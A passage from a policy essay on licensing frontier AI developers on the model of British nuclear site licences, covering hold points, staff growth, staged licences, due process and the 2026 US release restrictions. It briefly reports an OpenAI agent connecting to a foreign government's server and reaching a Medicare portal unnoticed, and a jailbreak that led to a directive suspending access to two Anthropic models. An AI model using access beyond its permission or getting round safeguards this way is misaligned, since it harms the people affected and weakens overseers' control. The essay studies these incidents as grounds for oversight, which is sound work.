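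The deadline would not have affected the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach only because another incident in July led it to review earlier training and test runs, which Information Age numbered in the billions. Looking for similar cases after an incident is good practice, and a kind of learning that Sellafield's managers struggled with. But a regulator could ask why the agent's connection to a foreign government's server had raised no alarm at the time.

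Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after the email arrived. A reporting duty works only if a competent body receives the reports, and an American regulator would also need a way to reach its foreign counterparts quickly.

The regulator would check compliance through time-stamped logs and occasional drills, in which it plants a simulated breach and measures how long the company takes to report it. Companies would most likely fail by arguing about when they first "suspected" an incident. For example, an engineer might log a strange connection as a software fault and leave it in a queue for a month before the 72 hours for reporting began.

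### Hold points and Anthropic's delay

> **Hold points.** The licensee shall not begin a large training run, use a new frontier model for capabilities research, or release it until the safety committee and the challenge team have reviewed the safety case and the regulator has consented.

The nuclear sources are conditions 19, 21 and 22. Condition 21 bars the licensee from operating a plant, except to commission it, before considering the test results. An AI developer has an equivalent choice between testing a new model and using it to help develop the next one.

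On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. According to Rojas, no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse detection software, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

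Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

Of the two measures, the pretraining delay is closer to a hold point. Anthropic set a standard that it had not yet met, stopped before a definite stage, and said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. A nuclear licensee would also have to submit a safety case and get ONR's consent, whereas Anthropic decides for itself what the standard is and whether it has met it.

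The 14-day wait is only a delay, because it ends whatever the tests have found. To make it a hold point, Anthropic would have to keep the model out of capabilities research until an independent reviewer had examined the results. Two weeks may also be too short for that review. ONR typically asks for three months, and Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend.

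Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research |
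| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research |

The pretraining delay has so little effect in the model partly because other research continues during it. These estimates are very uncertain and measure only time. A hold point is also meant to find faults while the company can still correct them easily. Spending six weeks fixing weak security could matter a great deal even if it delayed dangerous capabilities by only three days.

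Anthropic's restraint puts it at a commercial disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies do sometimes accept such delays. Nolan (2026) reported that in the summer, after incidents with their models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. But a company that stops voluntarily can't make its rivals stop. A licence would impose the same hold point on every developer in the country, though not on foreign ones.

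An inspector could check compliance by comparing the date of consent with the date the chips began work. A developer might evade the condition by dividing a large run into several smaller ones, much as nuclear companies might split up a large modification. It could also start the run late in the regulator's review and then complain about the cost of idle chips, which would pressure the regulator to consent.

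### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

A nuclear licence covers a mapped site, and condition 2 requires the licensee to keep intruders out. An AI developer may train models in rented data centres in several states while its staff work anywhere. A regulator could instead license the company and require it to register every place where it trains models or stores weights. Condition 25 already requires nuclear licensees to keep comparable records of the amount and location of their radioactive material. A developer could still move its training abroad, but within one country the lack of a fixed site is mostly an administrative problem.

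Having one company both design and operate its models also looks manageable. A nuclear operator often buys its reactor from a vendor, so ONR expects the operator to have a "design authority", an in-house group that understands the design and its safe limits. An AI developer that runs its own models has no handover in which knowledge can get lost, but it also has no customer who can refuse a bad design before operating it. A challenge team and a hold point before internal use could partly take the customer's place.

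Frequent changes are more troublesome. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining automatic monitoring of fast-changing software with reviews after major events and periodic deep assessments of slower-moving things, including governance and safety culture. This supports the earlier argument for licensing the developer, which changes more slowly than its models. Like ONR, the regulator would still have to rely on the company to sort minor changes from major ones.

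Three differences between the nuclear and AI cases are serious, and the first concerns theft. A careful count will show that plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a count won't reveal the theft. No later order to the developer can recover the copies either. The best response is to require strong security before training starts, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for its delay. This makes theft less likely but doesn't help once the weights have been stolen.

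The lack of agreed safe operating limits is probably worse, because several of the draft conditions depend on them. Condition 23 requires a nuclear licensee to derive safe limits for each operation from its safety case and to stay within them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might make such a case. Its illustrative target is a risk below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For current systems, the developer could argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For much more capable systems, it would need to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

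A regulator could start with limits on what a model may do, such as which outside systems an agent may contact and how much money it may spend. Inspectors can test these limits, and an effective one might have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal. Testing them wouldn't show whether it is safe to train a more capable model. The committee, the challengers and the regulator would all be relying on judgement about that, and the company could reasonably dispute their judgement.

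The other serious problem is that the nuclear conditions assume qualified people perform or supervise every task that affects safety, while AI systems now do much of an AI developer's work. According to Quartz (2026), Claude accounted for more than 80% of contributions to Anthropic's code by mid-2026, and engineers were merging eight times as much code each day as two years earlier. If the number of reviewers has not grown nearly as fast as the code, they must examine a smaller share of it or rely on another AI system to help.

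A baseline of posts could therefore look adequate while supervision got steadily worse. To track the work as well as the people, a developer could name a competent person for each kind of work it gives to AI, measure how much of the output that person examines, and treat a large increase in automation as a reorganization. This would help for a while, but if the systems start producing work that even a competent person can't judge, the regulator would have to restrict the work itself.

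### What withdrawing a licence could achieve

Withdrawing a developer's licence would stop it from training new models. It could also end access to any model the company runs on its own computers. This might harm customers, such as a hospital or a power company, that had built their systems around the model and had no replacement ready. As at a nuclear site, a direction to stop one activity would usually be a better first step. For example, the regulator could halt capabilities research while the existing service continued under supervision.

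The weights would still exist after the licence ended, and a company with no income might guard them badly. British law handles a similar problem by keeping some duties in force. Under the Act, a company that has held a nuclear site licence remains a licensee permanently, even after revocation. An AI law would need equivalent duties to guard or delete weights, preserve records and report incidents. The regulator could also have the weights moved to another licensee, which is far easier than moving nuclear waste. The new holder would still need people who understood the model.

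None of this works for weights that a developer has already published, since withdrawing the licence would only prevent the next release. Developers that publish their weights therefore need a stricter hold point before release than those that keep them private.

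## Licensing new and fast-growing developers without a track record

The best evidence of a company's culture is how its people behaved in past disputes, and a new company has had few. A company that has grown fast may have records of many disputes, but most of its current staff may not have been involved in them.

### How growth dilutes a record

Suppose an AI developer starts the year with 500 employees and ends it with 1,000. Even if nobody leaves, half the staff will then have worked there for less than a year. This stays true if the company keeps doubling every year at a steady pace. After three years it has 4,000 employees, and at most one in eight was there at the start.

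Departures raise the share of newcomers. If a company's headcount grows by a factor of *g* in a year, and a fraction *d* of those employed at the start leave, the share with less than a year's service at the end is 1 − (1 − *d*)/*g*.

| Growth in a year | Newcomers if nobody leaves | Newcomers if 10% of the original staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% |
| Half as large again | 33% | 40% |
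| Double | 50% | 55% |
| Triple | 67% | 70% |

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year after French-Owen joined. By the end of that year, French-Owen had been there longer than about 70% of the staff.

If a company doubles its staff every year, at most half of its current employees were there for last year's culture survey, and at most a quarter were there for a release two years ago. ONR advises companies to assess themselves fully at least every five years. Five years would be too long for this company, because at most about 3% of the staff at one assessment would have been there for the previous one.

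The number of new staff probably overstates the problem of rapid growth, since senior people make the important decisions and may stay longer than junior staff. Newcomers also learn from the people around them. But a team made up almost entirely of newcomers has few people to learn from, and its members may keep the habits of their last employer. An assessor would learn more from length of service in each team, and among the people who approve releases, than from the company-wide average.

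### Asking for more at each stage

ONR doesn't expect a new company to be fully capable when it applies for a licence. Its requirements build up in steps, which ONR sets out in its 2026 guide for applicants:

1. **Entry.** The applicant needs a credible plan for its plant and enough core competence to deal with regulators during licensing. It also needs credible plans to develop the rest of its capability before ONR grants the licence.
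2. **Application.** Procedures for eight "building block" conditions must be fully developed. They cover definitions, records, training, competent persons, the nuclear safety committee, safety cases, management systems and organizational capability.
3. **Shadow working.** The applicant tries out its procedures for long enough to correct faults and test them again. ONR reviews how they performed.
4. **Grant.** A further group of procedures must be in place, and the applicant must formally confirm that it considers itself ready.
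5. **After the grant.** The remaining procedures must be ready before the activity they govern, so a company needs its commissioning procedures before it commissions anything. ONR controls the main stages through hold points.

The building blocks are mostly about people and decisions. A company that has them can, in principle, work out the rest itself, but a company with excellent maintenance instructions and no competent managers probably can't.

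ONR can also use the later steps to supervise the company's own growth. According to ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites* (2022), the regulator can use licence conditions such as condition 36, and hold points during construction and commissioning, to control parts of an organization's capability that were not fully developed when it got its licence. A company that is behind on recruitment may therefore have to wait before starting the next stage.

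Shadow working comes closest to solving the lack of a track record, because it creates one. ONR expects the most shadow working from a newly formed company or an existing licensee taking over another company's site. A licensee that is only extending its own site may need little or none, because ONR already knows how it works.

### Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C

In November 2012 ONR granted NNB GenCo a licence to build Hinkley Point C. It was the first new licence for a British nuclear power station in 25 years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ONR had spent more than three years, and the equivalent of 6,000 days' work, on the company.

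NNB GenCo began following its procedures for licence condition 36 before it had a licence. In December 2011 inspectors talked to a sample of staff in posts that mattered to safety, to test whether they understood their roles. ONR's *NNB GenCo Licence Condition 36* (2012) records that the arrangements were still evolving and in early use, but the inspector judged them adequate for that stage of the project, partly because the company recognized what remained to be done and was making steady progress. According to ONR, another inspector carried out a "shadow inspection" of how the company applied its safety-case procedures.

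The company then had years to mature before it did anything that could affect nuclear safety. ONR's *Reports related to decision to grant licence* dates its assessment of the company's request to pour the first safety-related concrete to March 2017. Much of the wait had little to do with the company's organization. ONR noted after licensing that the schedule was held up pending a final investment decision, while the company kept developing its organization.

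More than 13 years after the licence, growth and reorganization were still causing problems. In February 2026 inspectors examined the quality department, which had been reorganized several times. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) records that the department had enough competent staff, but the company had not fully established controls over how the department was changing, and ONR rated the company Amber for management systems. In May, ONR inspected how the company governed the work of bringing the plant into service and rated it Green for management systems and commissioning (ONR, *Hinkley Point C*, 2026). The two inspections covered different parts of the company, so the later result does not replace the earlier one.

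Sizewell C is a closer parallel to a fast-growing AI company. According to ONR, its developer set up a shadow nuclear safety committee in mid-2019. It applied for a licence in June 2020 and began shadow working in January 2022. At the time, about 250 people worked on the project, and the company planned to have about 450 by the end of that year.

Inspectors assessed this company's safety culture through three meetings followed by a dedicated inspection. They read its culture strategy, action plan and training materials, looked at staff surveys, and interviewed five of its leaders. ONR's *Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) concludes that the company's values were "known, understood, and being applied". The survey results were well above a British benchmark, although satisfaction with workload was steadily falling.

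Much of this evidence was about what the company intended to do. A company committee approved the culture strategy only in March 2022, and the company expected to recruit someone to lead its work on culture after the main investment decision. The inspectors also held only five interviews, well short of the 16 that ONR now suggests as a rough guide for a culture assessment, though they were mainly testing leaders' commitment. The judgement seems reasonable for a company that planned no significant activities before the investment decision, but it would be a poor basis for allowing a company to start a reactor.

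ONR postponed the licence anyway. The shareholders' agreement gave a holding company control of key safety and security policies, so the applicant was not the controlling mind of its own site. The applicant also lacked full rights to the land. ONR's *Progress update* (2022) states that the applicant had met almost all the other requirements. An inspector could establish both obstacles by reading legal documents, and the applicant could see exactly what it had to change.

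By the time it had changed them, it was a much larger organization:

| | First assessment, 2022 | Reassessment, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | About 250 people | 655 full-time equivalents |
| Posts on the nuclear baseline | About 160 | 323 |
| ONR's recommendation | Do not grant | Grant |

The two workforce figures may not count people in the same way. If they are comparable, at least about three in five of those working there in December 2023 had joined since the first assessment. ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024) covers six topics, including governance, training and quality, but not safety culture. Inspectors checked whether the board, which had changed considerably, paid attention to safety. But the finding that staff knew and applied the company's values dated from when the company was less than half the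 size.

The reassessment found problems that come with growth. The quality department had been understaffed, which had delayed planned work, and ONR made the company show progress before recommending the licence. Training arrangements also needed improvement. In the first assessment, inspectors had met employees who could describe a course that their training records showed they had never attended. A fast-growing AI developer could easily have the opposite problem, with records that show more training than employees have had.

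ONR (2024) announced Sizewell C's licence in May of that year. The company forecast that its own workforce would peak at 1,400 in 2033, but most of the people who build the station will work for other employers. Sizewell C's *Annual Report & Accounts FY25/26* (2026) forecasts around 17,000 direct and indirect jobs at the peak of construction. ONR licensed the company long before most of those workers arrived, so it will have to check their habits through inspections and hold points.

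### Companies with fewer than fifty safety posts

Sizewell C adopted much of its organization from Hinkley Point C, and both drew on staff from the energy company EDF. An independent start-up has no related company to draw on in this way. In March 2026 ONR published guidance for companies of this kind, *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations*. It applies to those that typically expect fewer than 50 posts on their nuclear baseline, such as the operator of a research reactor.

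A small company is likely to have "singletons", each the only person qualified to do something the licence requires. It may also have people who hold two roles, which ONR calls "double hatting". ONR accepts that small companies can hardly avoid either. It expects a company to show that anyone with two roles has the competence and time for both, and to plan for the loss of people it can't quickly replace.

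ONR also warns that safety culture can suffer if much of the workforce leaves in a short period. Small companies may find it harder to keep people because they offer fewer promotions. Suppose three of an AI start-up's six model testers leave together to found a rival. The start-up may have lost everyone who remembered why it once delayed a release. It can replace the testers in a few months, but the new ones won't know which managers welcome bad news.

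A small licensee still needs a nuclear safety committee and independent internal challenge. ONR lets it match the size of the challenge function to its risks and accepts that there will be fewer layers of management between the committee and the engineer who wrote the proposal. That could be an advantage, since bad news passes through fewer people before it reaches the committee. But in a company of 30, the challenger may know the engineer well and find it harder to criticize their work.

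Other requirements are lighter too. The guidance lists six conditions that a small applicant will probably need procedures for when it applies, compared with eight in ONR's general guide. Small companies can contract out more of their technical work if they understand it well enough to specify and judge it. They can focus shadow working on the riskiest early activities, because rehearsing everything would take a few busy people away from their jobs. ONR also promises to tell companies when they are doing more than the law requires.

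In return, ONR may look further into a small company's suppliers or parent. It also expects the company to be open about financial problems that could affect safety. An AI regulator would want to know about such problems too, because a start-up with three months of cash left has a strong motive to release its model before the money runs out.

ONR drew on the views of people who had worked for small licensees, but it has had little chance to test the approach because it has granted few licences to small nuclear companies in the last 30 years.

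### How British regulators start new banks

British bank regulators have more experience with start-ups. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, can authorize a new bank with restrictions while the bank finishes hiring staff, building its systems and raising capital. During this stage, called mobilisation, the bank can usually hold no more than £50,000 in total deposits, and it normally has up to 12 months to qualify for a full licence. The restricted licence helps the bank recruit and raise money, because employees and investors can see that a regulator has accepted its plan.

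Three banks show how differently this can go:

- Monzo, a mobile bank, received a restricted licence in August 2016 and had the restrictions lifted in April 2017.
- Bank North, a lender to small businesses, received one in August 2021. It could not raise enough capital and began winding itself down in October 2022.
- Revolut received one in July 2024, when it already had about nine million British customers for its payment services. It was still in mobilisation a year later.

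Three cases are too few to estimate a completion rate. Bank North's failure was in one sense a success for the regulator, because the cap meant that hardly any savers' money was at risk when the plan collapsed. Revolut's case suggests that a large, fast-growing company may take longer to satisfy a regulator than a small new one, presumably because there is more to examine. Revolut could keep running its payments business while it waited, which made the delay easier to bear.

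The deposit cap works because a bank's deposits roughly limit how much savers can lose if it fails. An AI regulator has no equally good measure of potential harm. A cap on computing power is the obvious substitute, but a model can be more capable than its training computation suggests, as o1-mini showed.

### A staged licence for an AI developer

A new AI laboratory could go through similar stages. The table is an illustration and uses the draft conditions set out earlier.

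| Stage | What the laboratory must have | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A credible plan and a few people who understand the main hazards | Small experiments that need no licence |
| Application | A safety committee, and procedures for training, competence, staffing and safety cases | Shadow working with a small model |
| Restricted licence | A challenge team in post; security and incident reporting that have passed drills | Training up to a computing limit, with no access for outsiders |
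| First large run | All the posts needed to test and secure the model | One run, with the regulator's consent |
| Release | Staff to monitor the model, and a record of how managers handled objections during training | Public release, with the regulator's consent |

During shadow working, a laboratory with 40 employees might train a small model and treat it as if it were the most capable in the world. The safety committee would review the plan, and the challengers would write letters of concern. The regulator could also use the planted-error test suggested earlier and watch how managers responded. Three months of this might produce a dozen decisions for an assessor to examine.

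Everyone would know that the regulator was watching the rehearsal, though, and delaying a small model would do the developer little harm. The first real test of the culture would come when a delay threatened a funding round. The regulator should therefore give more weight to what happened during the first large run than to the rehearsal.

Time is a bigger difficulty. NNB GenCo poured its first safety-related concrete more than four years after it got its licence. An AI laboratory with enough chips might want to go from a restricted licence to a large run within months, and could double its staff in that time. A licence could require a new culture assessment once the people present for the last one make up only half of the current staff. If nobody left, a company that doubled every year would need an assessment every 12 months, and one that tripled every year would need one about every eight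 months. The regulator would have to work much faster than ONR did at Sizewell C, or the next assessment would be due before inspectors had finished the last one.

Established developers also reorganize in ways that make their records less useful. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Under the draft condition on reorganization, the company would have had to check which of those jobs were on its safety baseline and show who would take over their work.

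Anthropic transferred more than 100 employees to alignment and similar projects. If 100 of them joined a group of 200, a third of the enlarged group would be new to the work. The company's figures for length of service would not show the change, because the transferred employees already worked there. A regulator could ask the enlarged group to do a short period of shadow working before anyone relied on the group to approve a release. The company would keep its full licence and could carry on with everything else.

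### Whether culture tests protect incumbents

Critics can argue that these tests favour the companies that already dominate the industry. A large developer has years of records and can afford a department to prepare for inspections, and its managers may know the inspectors personally. If the industry helps to write the guidance, as the Safety Directors Forum does for British nuclear companies, the standard may come to describe how the large companies happen to work. A start-up with a better but unfamiliar way of handling dissent would then have to explain why it was different.

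The nuclear record partly supports this objection. ONR spent 6,000 days of work on the first new power station company in 25 years, and the next company was largely a copy of it.

A staged licence answers part of the objection. A newcomer can get a restricted licence without a complete organization, a long record or hundreds of employees, then use it to attract the people and money it needs for the next stage. A long record can also count against a company. The large developer imagined earlier, where the last two people who objected lost their projects, ought to find it harder to get a licence than a start-up where everyone speaks up.

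But staging postpones most of the cost without removing it. A newcomer must still meet the same requirements as its established rivals before it can train a frontier model, and it has to pay its staff while it waits. Bank North got a restricted licence but never had the restrictions lifted. Investors may also hesitate to fund a company that could spend a year under restrictions and then fail in the same way.

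The effect on competition would probably depend on the threshold for needing a licence. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models or train small ones, and a licence for frontier developers needn't apply to them. Start-ups that want to compete at the frontier already need enormous sums for chips, so a safety committee and a challenge team would add little to their costs. Delays in licensing could hurt them more. A regulator that wanted to keep the market open could commit to a deadline for each stage and apply the rule about new assessments equally to companies that already hold a full licence, so that fast-growing incumbents would face some of the same scrutiny as newcomers.

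### When the smallest company has the largest hazard

ONR can be lenient with small licensees because its guidance covers only those with lower hazards. In the nuclear industry, small organizations usually have lower hazards, since nobody can run a large power station with 30 people. ONR therefore does not have to decide how to treat a small licensee with high hazards.

An AI regulator would have to license some developers without a track record. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, had about 20 employees in early 2025, when investors were valuing it at around $30 billion. A company like that can rent chips and, increasingly, have AI systems do work that once needed hundreds of engineers. It might train a very dangerous model before it has a security department. The FRONTIER Act's revenue test would exempt this kind of company.

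ONR's underlying principle still helps because it makes the required effort proportionate to risk, and a company's small size changes only how it may meet the requirement. A small AI developer with a frontier model would therefore have to meet the full requirements, but could do so by whatever means were practical. It could share a challenge team with other small developers or hire outside evaluators, provided some of its own staff understood the findings and had the authority to act on them.

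Some posts are harder to share. If only one person knows how the model weights are protected, the company's security depends on that person staying healthy, loyal and available. ONR can accept posts that only one person is qualified to fill at a research reactor, because an accident there would have limited consequences. An AI regulator could accept them while a developer was below the computing limit, and require at least two qualified people for each critical post before the first large run. A laboratory of 20 people might have to grow to 35 to meet this rule, and its founders might object that they had stayed small to protect secrets and make decisions quickly. Both reasons could be sound, but the laboratory would still have nobody to take over if its only security engineer resigned during a training run.

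## Vagueness, discretion and due process

The founders of a 20-person laboratory can check whether they have two qualified people for each critical post. If the regulator told them instead that their safety culture was not good enough, they might not know what to fix, or whether a rival with the same faults had received a licence. They might have no practical way to prove the regulator wrong. They might also suspect that officials were really objecting to what their model wrote about the president. These complaints need separate remedies, because resolving one may not resolve the others.

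### Knowing what the licence requires

The complaint about notice has two premises. The first is that the state should not penalize a company for missing a standard that a careful company could not have worked out beforehand. The second is that nobody can work out what "a good safety culture" requires, since even ONR and the IAEA define the term differently.

Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, American courts strike down a law so vague that ordinary people must guess at its meaning, or that gives officials no real standard to apply. They tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a village required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and one shop argued that it could not tell which items the village meant. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because businesses can study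 a law before they act and can ask officials to explain it, and because a law with civil penalties can be less precise than one with criminal penalties. The Court said it would require more precision from a law that threatened free speech.

Some judges would be stricter about vagueness. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that civil penalties, including the loss of a professional licence, can be harsher than many criminal ones.

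Fair notice also limits an agency's power to penalize conduct that predates a change in its policy. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the agency had adopted its stricter policy only after the programmes aired. Similarly, if an AI regulator decided in June that challenge teams must report to the board, it probably could not penalize a company whose team had reported to the chief executive in May.

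The U.S. Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, and in 1989 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) apply that phrase case by case without an objective definition. But the NRC also has many detailed rules that tell companies what to do.

The best reply to the complaint that vague standards give companies too little notice is that companies learn what a standard means from guidance, past decisions and conversations with the regulator. British nuclear licensees have all three, and ONR's inspectors usually start with a milder response when the standard breached is a flexible goal. A new AI regulator would have no past decisions and few settled practices, so its first licensees would bear most of the burden of finding out what its standards meant.

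### Treating like cases alike

Even a company that understands the standard may doubt that officials will apply it evenly. Inspectors have to judge a company's culture, and their judgements vary.

Suppose each inspector, working independently, correctly passes or fails a company 80% of the time. Two inspectors assessing the same company would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and disagree the other 32%. If panels of three decided by majority, each panel would be right about 90% of the time, and two panels would disagree about 19% of the time. The 80% figure is invented, and real inspectors' mistakes are not independent. Colleagues with the same training may agree more often partly because they make the same mistakes.

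Precise rules would reduce this variation, but officials would still have discretion over which companies to inspect and which breaches to pursue. Rules can also treat unlike cases alike, for example by requiring the same committee at a company of 30 people and a company of 3,000. This is the strongest reply to the complaint about inconsistency, but it supports using fewer rules only if somebody checks how officials use their judgement.

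Courts offer some protection against inconsistent decisions. An American agency acts unlawfully if it treats similar companies differently without a good explanation, and in Britain a company can challenge unequal treatment as irrational. But with only about ten frontier developers, a regulator could nearly always find a real difference between any two of them to justify its decision.

### Challenging a refusal

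Critics also doubt that a company could overturn a bad decision. Judges mostly ask whether an official acted lawfully and reasonably, so a wrong decision can stand. Assessments of culture also rely on confidential interviews, so the company may be unable to answer the claims made against it. A developer that wins its case after a year may still have missed a whole generation of models.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts that might justify withdrawing the licence, and a chance to comply, before it starts withdrawal proceedings. The agency can skip this step if the breach was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action, and an AI regulator could often cite safety. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could suspend a horse trainer's licence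 before a hearing but required a prompt hearing afterwards. A company applying for its first licence has weaker rights, though the agency must normally give brief reasons for a refusal.

Until 2024, American courts usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress simply required developers to have "an adequate safety culture", a judge might have the last word on what the phrase meant. Congress can still leave such a judgement to an agency, and the Court gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that can do so. Judges would then check that the agency had stayed within its authority and explained itself properly. Judges still defer to agencies on facts, such as whether managers ignored a warning, so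 the ruling would help developers more in disputes over what the law means than in disputes over what an inspector found.

According to ONR's guide, British applicants have no statutory right of appeal against its licensing decisions. If assessors find shortfalls that would prevent ONR from granting a licence, they explain them and give the applicant a chance to fix them. If the shortfalls remain, the chief nuclear inspector can refuse the application and must then give the applicant written reasons. The applicant can ask ONR to review the process behind the decision, seek judicial review, or correct the faults and reapply.

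In judicial review, a judge asks whether ONR acted within its powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a decision that a reasonable regulator could have made. The company normally has at most three months to bring the case. If it wins, the judge will usually send the decision back to ONR, which may lawfully refuse again. Oddly, a company can ask a tribunal to reconsider an improvement notice about asbestos but not the refusal of its licence.

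Critics can overstate these limits. A judge can find that the regulator relied on a meeting that never happened, or ignored half the evidence, without assessing the company's culture. A court can also overturn a decision because it was based on secret criteria. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy that contradicted its published one. A legislature could also give AI developers the full appeal that nuclear applicants lack.

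### Leverage over speech and politics

A developer that needs permission several times a year has good reason to please whoever grants it. Its models answer millions of questions about politics, and an official who disliked the answers could refuse permission and cite poor safety culture as the reason. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, imagines officials asking a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

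American law forbids this kind of pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had used the threat of enforcement to make insurers stop doing business with it. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead, because officials may not coerce companies they regulate into punishing speech they dislike. But the group had evidence of a private meeting between the regulator and an insurer. A developer that received only a hint from an official might have no evidence to give a court.

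The wording of a licence could also be unconstitutional if the licence covers speech. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a city's permit scheme for newspaper racks that let the mayor add any terms he or she considered "necessary and reasonable". The Court feared that newspapers would censor themselves to keep the mayor's favour. ONR's power to attach any condition it considers necessary or desirable for safety is similarly broad, so an American legislature should be careful about copying it.

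Whether a model counts as speech is unsettled. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and ruled against the export licensing rules that covered it, but the court later withdrew the opinion. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the status of model weights unclear but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for them regardless. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate models with published weights.

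The Supreme Court set out procedural protections against film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the film was unprotected speech. An AI regulator could meet similar requirements for a single release. Applying them to a company licence would be harder, because the regulator would be judging years of conduct rather than one release.

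A licence based on a developer's staffing and internal challenge is further from regulating speech than one based on its model's answers. This gives the regulator a better argument in court, but officials could still misuse a neutral power as leverage over developers. The best answer to this objection is that governments already have leverage over AI companies through contracts, export rules and investigations, and a licence with published grounds and a right of appeal might be harder to abuse than those powers.

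### The release restrictions of 2026

Events in 2026 showed how much control US officials could exercise without a licensing law. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

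The White House AI order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It creates no rights that companies could enforce in court, and it leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) quotes a scholar who warned on the day of the signing that voluntary review could become a gatekeeping regime that favours incumbents and gives future administrations too much leverage.

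Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company shut both models off for everyone. The directive was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

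The letter did not explain the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a fair and transparent process set by statute. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders could not check its account against the government's because the government had not published one.

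The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 restricted (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively (DW).

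On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government had requested this limit but had not ordered it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. The administration had vetted the partners, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

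The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, listed basic facts that were still unknown: which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

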